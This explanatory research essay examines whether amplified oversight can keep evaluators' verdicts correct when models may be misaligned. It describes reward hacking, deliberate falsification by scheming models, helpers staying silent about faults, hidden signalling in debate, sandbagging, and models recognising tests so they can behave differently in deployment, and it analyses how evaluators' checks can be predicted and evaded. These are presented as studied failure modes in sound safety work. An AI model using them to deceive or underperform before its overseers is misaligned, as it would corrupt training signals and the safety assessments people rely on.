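# Can amplified oversight withstand misaligned models? What evaluators must know when a task has no answer key

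## What does it mean to amplify an evaluator, and what counts as ground truth?

Developers train language models partly on scores. A model produces a piece of work, an evaluator (a person or another model) scores it, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of work that score high. This depends on the evaluator being able to tell good work from bad, but models now produce work that human evaluators often cannot judge on their own. Amplifying an evaluator means giving it AI helpers, which may answer sub-questions, write critiques or argue against each other. The model being judged, or one of the helpers, may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the evaluator wants. What must an amplified evaluator know for its verdicts to stay correct in that case?

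### Training on an evaluator's scores

The best-known version of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's outputs. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them and to score the much larger number of outputs that training requires. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and how the reward model scores it, which is the only one of the three that the training algorithm receives.

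Suppose a model writes a literature review of forty studies on whether a drug lowers blood pressure. In one sentence, it falsely claims that the largest trial showed a benefit in patients over seventy. The evaluator has an hour and does not open the trial report. The sentence reads well, has a citation and makes the conclusion tidier, so the evaluator gives the review 8 out of 10. Another draft correctly reports that these patients did not benefit, but it leaves the conclusion unsettled and gets a 7. The training algorithm has no information about the drafts' merits except the two scores, so it shifts the model towards writing more like the draft that scored 8.

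A small formula makes the mechanism clearer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose an honest draft has a true quality of 7 and a false one has a true quality of 5, but the evaluator's bias toward tidy conclusions adds 3 to the false draft's score. The false draft then wins, 8 to 7. Noise tends to average out over many drafts, but bias does not, and a model can raise its score by improving its drafts or by triggering more bias, whichever is easier. The harm comes from biases that only some drafts trigger, because a bias that added the same amount to every draft would leave the ranking unchanged. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this point about automated judges, noting that a fixed bias cannot make a stronger judge's score fall while the training judge's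 score climbs.

Researchers call the outcome reward hacking, which means gaining a high score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task well. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which reward hacking occurs when raising the score on an imperfect proxy lowers the score on the true objective. Neither definition requires the model to intend it, so a model can drift into reward hacking just because flawed drafts kept scoring well.

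Wen and colleagues tested for the effect in ordinary RLHF, using two tasks for which they already had the correct answers. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer; in the other, it wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After training, they approved the question-answering model's outputs 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and the programs 14.3 points more often, but correctness barely changed. Wrong outputs had become more convincing. In one version of the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, the same failure as in the literature review. The effect is in the direction the formula predicts, but its size is a poor guide to what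 a patient expert would miss, because the models had only about seven billion parameters, very small by current standards, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments).

### Amplification and distillation

A second model could have helped the evaluator of the literature review by opening the trial report, finding the paragraph on older patients and putting it beside the disputed sentence. The evaluator would then have needed only a minute to see that the two conflict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would take a very long time to check the whole contract, but they can quickly judge a few lines that a second model has flagged. The goal of what the paper calls amplified oversight is feedback as good as a person would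 give if they understood all of the model's reasons for its output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision.

There is some evidence that even an unreliable assistant is useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), small groups of people answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. However, nobody had trained the model to mislead them, so its errors were accidental.

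If a person judges better with helpers than alone, developers can train the helpers on the improved judgements and repeat the process. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes this loop for question-answering. A human *H* receives a question, poses sub-questions to several copies of a model *X*, and combines the replies into an answer to the original question. The human and the copies together form a composite system, Amplify^H(*X*). Developers then train *X* to give in one step the answers that the composite reached slowly, which is called distillation. The improved *X* replaces the old copies, the composite becomes more capable, and *X* learns from it again. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the same idea as repeatedly training a model *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), a human answering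 a question with access to *M*.

At the start *X* answers at random, so the composite does no better than the human alone. *X* first learns to answer the questions that the human can answer unaided. The human can then break slightly harder questions into parts that *X* can answer, and *X* learns to answer those harder questions in turn. The same loop can produce an evaluator instead of an answerer, since the composite can supply the scores on which developers train a model. Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to need this option.

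The scheme depends on two assumptions. First, a human coordinating several copies of *X* must do better than one copy working alone, or *X* has nothing better to learn from. Second, the copies' answers must be good enough to build on, because the training loop has no outside measure of success. According to Christiano and colleagues, what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how the human combines the parts. An error the human misses therefore enters the training data, then the next *X*, and then the help the human receives in the next round.

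Their own experiments could not test either assumption very hard. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and replaced the human with a hand-written program. The loop learned the problems almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The loop worked well on these problems, but the experiments did not test whether people can split up real tasks, and the helpers had no objective that conflicted with the task.

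Amplification has two main forms. In decomposition, the evaluator splits a question into smaller ones, has helpers answer them, and combines the answers. In debate, two models argue against each other about a piece of work, and the evaluator, here called the judge, reads their arguments and decides.

### Ground truth, answer keys and opinions

To tell whether a helper improved an evaluator's verdicts, we have to compare them with the ground truth, which is whether the work is in fact correct or good. For the disputed sentence in the review, the ground truth is that the trial showed no benefit in patients over seventy, and this was true before anyone checked. An answer key is a record of ground truth that an evaluator can look up, such as a table in which a specialist has entered the result of each of the forty studies. The score of 8 is the evaluator's opinion, and we can't tell from the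 number alone whether it matches the ground truth.

Developers who have a full answer key don't need amplification for training. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they would use those labels instead of an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues train models on mathematics problems and reserve the reference answers for measuring how far the judge goes wrong. In most experiments on amplification, the researchers likewise have a key and the evaluator works without it.

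An answer key is a record of ground truth, and it can contain errors. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the "correct" answers came from three to five people with no time limit, so that key consists of careful opinion. Their programming task used an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested input. Such keys are usually still good enough to reveal a hurried evaluator's mistakes.

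Researchers often have no answer key for open-ended tasks and use a stronger evaluator instead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a weak grading model checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models then reviewed the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. During training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Mahmoud and colleagues decline to call the panel ground truth. It agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with each other, and a mistake shared by all three models would go undetected. Judges disagreed even after the model was trained with a much stronger grader. Those who used the checklists preferred the trained model,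 while those who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the model from before training. Without ground truth, researchers need further argument to decide which set of judges to believe.

Evaluators can access more of the ground truth on some tasks than on others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from crisp tasks, where success can be verified and experts agree, to fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. A formal proof is at the crisp end. Anthropic has announced that its model Claude wrote a complete, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over 11 days in the programming language Lean. A proof checker goes through every step mechanically, so the evaluator doesn't need to follow the argument, only confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. Code for an experiment is less crisp, because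 tests and reruns catch many faults but may miss the ones nobody thought to test for.

The literature review lies further along. A helper can check single claims in it, but competent readers will differ on whether it weighs forty studies fairly and whether it has left out a relevant one. The overall safety assessment is at the far end. It estimates the probability that a new model is not pursuing a hidden objective. Developers cannot safely put the model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to infer the answer from indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues class parts of this work as hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong as well as uncertain.

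### Two kinds of misaligned model

Reward hacking is a behaviour that can arise by drift. A more troubling possibility is a model whose behaviour is aimed at something other than good work. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contrasts two kinds of such model. A reward-seeking model does whatever it expects will earn a high score on the current task. A scheming model has a long-term goal of its own and scores well because good scores lead to deployment, where it can act on that goal. These motives need not be human-like desires. In related work, Redwood Research treats a motivation as a description of a model's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. According to the essay, both kinds should perform almost equally well in training, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart by their scores.

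They make the evaluator's job harder in different ways. Given the literature review, a reward-seeking model would put its effort into what the evaluator might check. It would get the citations and the summary table right, but it would word the sentence about older patients however reads best, because nobody seems likely to verify it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls this Potemkin work. A better-informed evaluator helps directly here because the model works on whatever might be checked, and Redwood expects that fairly little training on better scores would redirect its effort.

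A model with its own goals could write accurate reviews for a year and falsify only the one that matters to its goal, so its ordinary work would give the evaluator no warning. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, considers schemers the scariest class of model for reasons like this. Accurate scores might not have prevented such a goal from forming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* traces misalignment both to flawed rewards and to undesired goals that emerge in situations unlike those in training. In that account, amplified oversight is aimed at the flawed rewards. A model can also pursue a hidden goal without giving a false verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use a mathematical model to show that a debater can keep its chance of winning while using its choice among acceptable reports to convey something unrelated to the question.

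Redwood calls its analysis speculative and expects real models to blur the boundaries between these idealised types. The misbehaviour it reports in current systems, such as writing expected test results directly into code or playing down problems, looks more like reward-seeking than scheming.

The distinction applies to helpers too. A reward-seeking model that earns its score by finding faults has reason to report them even in the work of an identical copy, because it seeks only its own reward. Redwood expects this to hold until the faults become too subtle for developers to confirm, since reporting them would then earn nothing. A scheming helper might not report even an obvious fault if silence served a goal it shared with the model under review. If a helper raises no objection to the sentence about older patients, the evaluator can be reassured only if the helper checked the sentence and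 had something to gain from reporting a fault.

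## Why must the evaluator be at least as well informed as the model?

The evaluator of the literature review never opened the report of the largest trial. If the model had read that report, it could have predicted that its false sentence about older patients would score well. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem, his name for the general difficulty of rewarding a model correctly when it may have information about its own output that the evaluator lacks.

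### When an honest estimate is enough

The setting has two agents. A model A receives a task *x* and produces a piece of work *y*. An evaluator B looks at both and returns a number, which is A's whole reward. B cares about U(*x*, *y*), the true value of the work, but cannot observe it and so reports a best estimate:

reward for A = E_B[U(*x*, *y*)]

The right-hand side is the value B expects the work to have, given everything B knows. When does training A on B's estimates also make A better at U?

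Training model A on evaluator B's rewards leads A to choose well if B knows everything relevant that A knows. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, gives the argument. When A chooses between two drafts, it picks the one with the higher reward. The reward is B's estimate of true value, so B must expect that draft to be better. Since B has all of A's information, nothing A knows could overturn B's ranking, and we should agree that A chose well. The argument assumes that A always picks the option with the higher reward, even in situations unlike its training.

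B can still make mistakes. If neither A nor B knows that one trial's database contains a recording error, B will overrate a review that relies on it, but A cannot exploit an error it can't foresee. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, states that from A's point of view, maximising B's score is the same as maximising U if the score is an efficient estimate of U relative to A. A market price is efficient relative to a trader who can't predict which way it will move. Similarly, A must be unable to tell whether B's score for any output is too high or too low.

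That condition fails as soon as A notices something relevant that B has missed. B overrated the false draft of the review by three points, which was enough for it to beat the honest draft. If A knows that the sentence is false, it can predict B's error and gain those points by submitting the false draft.

### Why greater ability does not close the gap

Christiano's first example was meant to show that cleverness alone doesn't protect an evaluator from these problems. A has to write an original critical analysis using a library, and B has to make sure that A hasn't copied it. Suppose the library holds a million books and B has time to compare the analysis with a hundred of them. If A copies a chapter from an obscure book, A knows which book it used, but B has to search for it. Even if B is the better critic and the faster reader, a hundred books chosen at random have only a one in ten thousand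 chance of including the right one.

In this version, a log of the books that A opened would solve the problem, unless A had memorised the book during training. The source would then be stored somewhere in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. B could try to inspect A's internal processing, but Arbital notes that B would then have to understand how that processing works. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the open problem of how to extract a model's knowledge. Access to all the data that A receives is not enough for B either. Christiano later gave the example of a model that defends a computer network, where B could watch every bit that crosses an interface and still not recognise the sequence that lets an attacker in.

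A toy model simplifies the problem further. An oracle is a function that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. This one takes a string of 40 binary digits and returns a random-looking string of 80, always the same one for the same input. The only way to find the input behind a given output is to try inputs until one matches. A's task is to output an 80-digit binary string that did *not* come from the oracle. The honest method is to toss a coin 80 times. To cheat, A picks an input, queries the oracle once and submits the output, which could then serve as a secret signal to anyone who knows the input.

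There are 2^40 possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. If B makes 2^20 queries, roughly a million times as many as A made, it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding A's input. B therefore has to give honest and cheating strings practically the same score, so training does not favor honesty. Arbital uses puzzles like this as a cleaner version of a more familiar request, for pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages.

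If the task is reversed, so that A must output a string that *did* come from the oracle, B still can't check the string unaided. But A can give B the input that produced it, and B can confirm it with a single query. The input is a short proof that the work is good. When the string must not come from the oracle, the only short proof is one that the work is bad, and it is the cheating model that has it.

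In the literature review, a model can show that it reported a result accurately by pointing to the paragraph in the trial report. It has no comparably short way to show that it left out no relevant trial, although anyone who finds an omitted trial can immediately disprove this. A comment on Arbital's page notes that realistic cases have many arguments on both sides, so the question becomes how to elicit the negative ones.

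### Refusing what you don't understand, and paying for explanations

B could give a low score to anything whose merits it can't see for itself. Christiano objects that this wastes much of what makes a capable model useful. Some actions reliably turn out well for reasons that are very hard to work out, and a developer who ruled them out would fall behind those who allowed them. It is also unclear what the rule would forbid, because almost any action has some consequences that B understands and many that it doesn't.

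Another option is to have A write an explanation alongside the work and give A a bonus based on how much B learns from it. But an explanation that reveals a fault also lowers the score for the work. Suppose an honest essay scores 7 and A has nothing surprising to reveal about it. A copied essay scores 8 if B doesn't find out that it was copied and 2 if A names the source, in which case A also gets a bonus of *w*.

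| What A does | Score for the work | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest essay | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Copies and says nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Copies and names the source | 2 | *w* | 2 + *w* |

With these numbers, A never does best by writing the honest essay. A does best by copying and keeping quiet if the bonus is below 6, and by copying and then confessing if it is above 6. In the second case, B is rewarding A for producing faults worth explaining.

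Saunders proposed a fix in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. B scores the work before reading its explanation, using what it learned from every earlier explanation, and adds a bonus only for new information. The first time A copies and confesses, it gets 8 plus the bonus, so confessing doesn't lower its reward. The second time, B recognises the trick and gives A 2 with no bonus, so A does better with honest work, which scores 7.

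The repair needs explanations that carry over from one case to the next. Learning that one essay copies a particular book does little to help B catch an essay that copies a different one. Saunders acknowledges this and adds that training becomes harder because A earns the bonus only once for each kind of explanation. A may also be able to carry out a trick before it can explain it well enough for B to follow. Finally, the scheme treats each task as a separate episode, so A gains nothing by saving a trick for later. That is a fair description of a reward-seeking model, but a scheming model would have good reason to hide its best trick.

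### Ascription universality

If B can't rely on explanations, B has to know what A knows whether or not A reveals it. In 2019 Christiano tried to define this requirement precisely, calling it ascription universality.

The first step is to define when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. We can't demand that it be more accurate on every question, because true information sometimes moves a person in the wrong direction. Learning that a trial was large and well run should raise our confidence in its result, and the result may still be false. Christiano's definition asks whom *we* would trust instead. Let E be our own expectations, E₁ the evaluator's and E₂ the model's. Then E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the two of them believe,

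E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The left side is our best guess about X after we learn Φ. The right side is what we then expect the evaluator's estimate of X to be. The formula requires the two to be equal whatever we learn about either party's beliefs.

Let X be 1 if the trial showed a benefit in older patients and 0 otherwise. Suppose we learn that the evaluator puts the probability of a benefit at 0.9, while the model's internal workings indicate that it puts the probability at 0.1. If the evaluator dominates the model, our own estimate should still be 0.9, because the evaluator's estimate already accounts for whatever led the model to 0.1. If we would instead shift towards 0.1, perhaps because we suspect that only the model opened the trial report, then the model has information the evaluator lacks and dominance fails.

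The second step is to say what a model believes. Asking it is of little use, since a misaligned model may not answer honestly. Christiano's definition therefore covers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the model. For example, we can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves what it believes about the position. An ascription is unreasonable if the method of ascribing beliefs, rather than the model, does the work of finding the answer. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to everything. It would be silly to say this program knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it gives the right answer when asked.

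No single evaluator could dominate every possible model, because there is always a more sophisticated model. Christiano instead considered a family of evaluators, one for each model C, and called the family ascription universal if the evaluator built for C always dominates C. Ideally, that evaluator would need only slightly more computing power than C. One of his candidates for a universal family was a sufficiently long debate between perfect debaters. He thought none of the practical versions he listed, which replace perfect debaters with trained ones, would plausibly be universal without some further mechanism.

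Even an evaluator that met the definition would leave some gaps. Dominance is relative to our own judgement, so an evaluator could meet the definition by giving us convincing but invalid arguments, as the Alignment Newsletter points out. The definition also covers only what the model knows now. Suppose a model behaves well until someone factors RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. During training this model has no plan to deceive anyone, so there is no plan for a universal evaluator to know about. The newsletter also credits Evan Hubinger with the point that training might compress the results of a search for opportunities to deceive into something like a lookup table. We would not normally say that a lookup table believes anything, so the evaluator has to be better informed than the whole training process as well as the resulting model.

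### Public checks and withheld checks

The evaluator does not always need information that the model lacks. Developers can publish a proof checker's source code and give the model unlimited time to study it without giving the model an advantage. If the checker has no bugs and the formal statement is the intended one, the checker's verdict is correct, so the model can pass only by supplying a valid proof.

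A reviewer may have time to check only ten of the forty studies in a model's literature review. If the reviewer always checks the first ten, a model that can predict this can make its one false claim about the eleventh, and the reviewer will never find it. If the reviewer instead picks ten at random after the model has submitted the review, the chance of finding the false claim is 25%. This improvement requires no more effort or skill from the reviewer, because it comes from the model being unable to predict which studies will be checked.

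We therefore have to distinguish between knowing every relevant fact that the model knows and having a check that the model cannot anticipate. The proof checker meets the first condition for the question it decides and needs no secret. The random reviewer knows less than the model about thirty of the forty studies and relies on secrecy to make up for it. Secrecy alone does not help, however, because an evaluator who deducted points by rolling dice would be completely unpredictable but would give the model no reason to do better work.

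Training on enough scores can also teach a model which studies the reviewer checks, even if nobody tells it. The models that Wen and colleagues trained received only scores, yet they learned what persuades a hurried evaluator. If the reviewer chooses studies by a fixed habit, the check will probably lose its value over a long training run. Choosing them at random each time avoids this problem because there is no pattern to learn from the scores.

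The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to deploy a model. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a principal who wants to delegate a task to an agent that may or may not share their preferences. The principal can't punish the agent or restrict what it does, but can run tests that resemble the real task and use the results to decide whether to deploy it. These tests are informative only if the agent can't tell them from the real task, since a misaligned agent that recognised them would behave well during testing and then follow its own preferences once deployed.

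### How rarely can a check succeed and still deter?

A 25% chance of detection is optimistic, since in the plagiarism example it was one in ten thousand. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders argues that even a tiny chance can be enough if the penalty is large. The paper cites Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain to outweigh the profit of the offence. Saunders proposes finding a method that detects forbidden behaviour with a probability above zero, then setting the penalty in inverse proportion to that probability.

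Real checks also raise false alarms, so we need to include those. Let *g* be what the model gains by cheating successfully, *p* the probability that the check detects cheating, *f* the probability that it wrongly flags honest work, and *P* the penalty. We measure everything relative to the normal reward for honest work:

expected payoff from cheating = (1 − *p*)*g* − *pP*

expected payoff from honest work = −*fP*

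Honest work pays better when

*P* > (1 − *p*)*g* / (*p* − *f*)

Suppose the check finds 1% of cheating (*p* = 0.01) and a successful cheat gains 1 point. The penalty needed then depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate *f* | Penalty must exceed | Average cost to an honest model at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 110 | 0.11 |
| 0.005 | 198 | 0.99 |
| 0.009 | 990 | 8.91 |
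| 0.01 or more | no penalty works | – |

A check that misses 99% of cheating can still deter it without penalizing honest work too heavily, if it flags only one honest piece of work in a thousand. The penalty needed to deter cheating grows without limit as the false-alarm rate *f* approaches the detection rate *p*, and honest models lose far too much well before the two are equal. With a false-alarm rate of 0.009, an honest model loses nearly nine points per task on average and would decline the work if it could do so without penalty. Once *f* reaches *p*, raising the penalty hurts honest work at least as much as it hurts cheating.

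Most of the penalties may also fall on honest reviews. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews contain deliberate falsehoods. With *p* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.001, the check flags about one of those 100 and about ten of the 9,900 honest ones. The incentive still favors honesty, but a developer who looked at the flagged reviews would find that most were honest.

In the oracle example, false alarms are practically impossible because a matching input proves that A cheated. B's million queries give a detection probability of about one in a million, so a penalty of slightly more than a million points would be enough to deter cheating. This assumes, as Saunders states at the outset, that the learning agent correctly models the modified reward. A training algorithm that learns only from the scores it receives would get, on average, one penalty per million cheats. In a run of a hundred thousand cheats, it would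 most likely get none, and its scores would only reinforce cheating. When detection is this unlikely, the penalty deters only a model that understands the rule and expects the evaluator to apply it.

A large penalty can also distort a model's choices when it is uncertain whether its work breaks the rules. Saunders imagines a model choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that an original essay may accidentally resemble one of their books. If the penalty is enormous, the model will choose the blog post, even if the Shakespeare essay would be worth more. It will also favor work whose faults would be hard to detect, which is nearly the opposite of what the evaluator wants. Saunders proposes scaling the penalty by the actual chance of detection in each case, so that its effect on the model's choice depends only on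 how likely the work is to break a rule. Evaluators seldom know that chance, so he suggests using a cautious lower estimate, which preserves the deterrent but only partly corrects the model's excessive avoidance of risk.

The value of *p* that matters is also the one for the particular cheat the model chooses. A reviewer may detect 1% of false claims overall but only 0.05% of false claims about statistical methods. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the overall detection rate looks safe, but no penalty deters a model that knows about this weakness. To learn either rate, someone must already have a set of reviews with known faults.

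### Is checking easier than doing?

Many people think the informed oversight problem is overstated, because checking work is usually easier than doing it. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often expose a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. The intuition also has mathematical support. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true statements about a computer program with checking proposed statements, and give a precise sense in which finding them is harder. They also prove, for both finding and checking, a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result about what no general procedure can decide about programs.

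In that comparison, though, the checker receives the statement to be checked. An evaluator receives only the work, and nobody has yet proposed the statement that matters most, such as "the third paragraph misreports the largest trial". The famous cases in which checking is easy have a similar limitation. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve. This doesn't show that checking is easier than solving for tasks outside NP. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

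Sudoku shows how little it takes to lose the advantage. Anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Arbital imagines instead that A fills in only some of the cells and that its work is good if those cells belong to some complete solution. B may be perfectly able to solve the puzzle, but if the puzzle has several solutions, B's own may differ from A's and so tells B little about A's cells. (On an ordinary nine-by-nine grid a computer would soon settle the question, so the example needs a much bigger one.)

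An obvious response is to ask A for the complete grid. More generally, an evaluator can refuse borderline work and insist on work that is plainly good. Christiano makes this point about programs, saying that if he asked for a program that stops and got one whose behaviour he couldn't determine, he would send it back. This works well when a plainly good version can be produced with reasonable effort. It works less well against a model that is trying to deceive, because the model will supply work that only looks plainly good. For example, a single deliberate weakness could be anywhere in a piece of software, so a reviewer has to check all of it.

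Christiano answers that a second model can search for weaknesses and the reviewer can confirm them, since confirming a weakness is much easier than finding it. After looking at entries to a contest for programs with concealed malicious behaviour, he thought that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Sceptics reply that this sample is biased, because people would never list as examples the tricks they can't recognise even after an explanation. Christiano has a good rejoinder for software, where someone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by breaking into the system.

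The objection is therefore strong when a demonstration can settle the matter. It is weaker when the question is whether a review weighs forty studies fairly, because a critic can explain the alleged bias at length and still leave the evaluator unsure whether the critic is right. Even when a flaw is easy to confirm, somebody has to find it first and want to report it.

### Models that hold back

The model discussed so far tries to make its work look better than it is. A model with goals of its own may also have reasons to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If developers test whether it can break into computers, a poor result may persuade them to deploy it with fewer safeguards, or leave them unaware of a weakness that it could exploit later. If they ask it how to supervise models like itself, it may withhold its best ideas because those would constrain it most.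 A model that only seeks reward has no such motive when the score is accurate, because holding back would lower its score.

Carlsmith suggests that, with rare exceptions, developers can overcome sandbagging with existing training methods if the model is capable of the task but not wildly superhuman, and they can check whether it has done the task. He is unsure whether this is true. In his example, developers want a model to hack a computer that they don't know how to hack themselves, and only a successful hacker could make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can reward the model when the banana appears without understanding the attack, and training should gradually bring out the ability that the model already has.

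The main difficulty is that training can only reward what the model tries. If a sandbagging model makes a real effort once in a billion tries and the developers can run only a million, they will almost certainly never see a real effort to reward.

A model that sandbags in this way takes a risk. If the developers know how to do the task, perhaps because another model showed them, they can train the model directly on demonstrations, which may also change its motives. The model can therefore safely hold back only on tasks that it is confident nobody else can do. Sometimes it could be very confident of this. In one thought experiment, copies of a model share a secret phrase that signals when to act together. Developers could test a candidate phrase by watching how another copy responds to it, but they have no demonstration of the real phrase to train on, and the model can avoid ever producing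 it in training.

Carlsmith's hypothesis also depends on what "checkable" means. A task is checkable only if developers can *know* that the model did it, even if they couldn't have done it themselves. If a model can produce a fake that looks more convincing than the real thing, the task was not checkable, so the fake doesn't refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis covers very little, however, if models can produce such fakes for many tasks. AI assistance could make more tasks checkable, since a model that developers have induced to find software weaknesses can help them check other software. But each such expansion has to begin with a task on which developers can establish the ground truth.

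The blue banana supplies that ground truth because it is either on the screen or it isn't, but a request for ideas about how to supervise models supplies none. The developers can score how promising the ideas seem, but a model that offers a plausible second-rate idea and withholds a better one may get the same score as a model doing its best. Further training on those scores would make the ideas look more promising but give the model no reason to share the better one.

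## Why is ground truth scarce in open-ended work?

If a model is told to hack a computer and make it display a blue banana, anyone can check the screen to see whether it succeeded. Most research produces a document, such as a literature review or a safety assessment, and checking whether it is correct may take more time than anyone has or depend on an event that hasn't happened yet. Ground truth is scarce for different reasons in different tasks, and capable helpers can overcome some of these much more easily than others.

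### Why there may be nothing to look up

If twenty competent researchers each reviewed the same forty blood-pressure studies, they would write twenty different reviews, and several would be good. A specialist's review is therefore a poor answer key, because another review can differ from it without being wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Few people knew more about these questions, but Kirgis and colleagues warn that the graders might prefer their own approach.

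Experts may also disagree about the same piece of work. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Experts agree more when the questions are narrower. For *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three social scientists used a common checklist to look for critical defects in 280 pieces of AI-assisted research. Their average agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the experts were right, because all three could have the same blind spot.

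Sometimes the answer comes too late to help. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. Bowkis and colleagues use this as an example of an error that a whole field shared until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If a referee in 1870 had rejected a paper for doubting the aether, nobody could have shown him his mistake for decades. In other cases the answer never comes. For example, if a developer turns down a research proposal, nobody learns what the research would have found.

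Some outcomes are too dangerous to test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the problem to drug development. Giving a drug to a patient is the most direct test, but the patient may die if the drug fails. An experiment in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a person. The note contrasts this with training a model to make money. A company could let the model trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and eventually run a business. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last. The company can probably survive several failures, but a developer who deploys a misaligned superhuman model may not get to try again.

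Finally, the work may be too long to check. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In controlled trials summarised by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts, and training helped little. The document may also leave out what a reviewer needs to see. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes work by Luo and colleagues on hidden methodological failures in AI-written papers. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits had access to records of how the AI system had done the work.

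Helpers should be most useful when the work is long, because the facts already exist and someone only has to find them. Helpers can't make an outcome arrive sooner or make a dangerous test safe.

### How research can mislead without a scheming model

In a May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan to hand safety research over to AI agents in stages. Agent N works with human researchers to study its successor, Agent N+1, and together they estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming. If this overall safety assessment looks good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

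Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agents and the humans could, in good faith, produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. An early agent could scheme and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to make the next agent safe, though in that case the developers would at least know they have no solution.

Ground truth is scarce on hard-to-supervise tasks, where people's judgements are systematically wrong. A task can be fuzzy without having this problem. It is hard to write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses reliably, so developers can train a model on their judgements. Bowkis and colleagues say much the same about ordinary writing. Safety research seems to include several hard-to-supervise tasks. Researchers have to decide what a test of honesty in an artificial setting implies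 about behaviour in the world, how to combine many uncertain results, and which lines of research deserve more resources. Work that looks well defined can depend on similar judgements. For example, an agent that automatically searches for misbehaviour must choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

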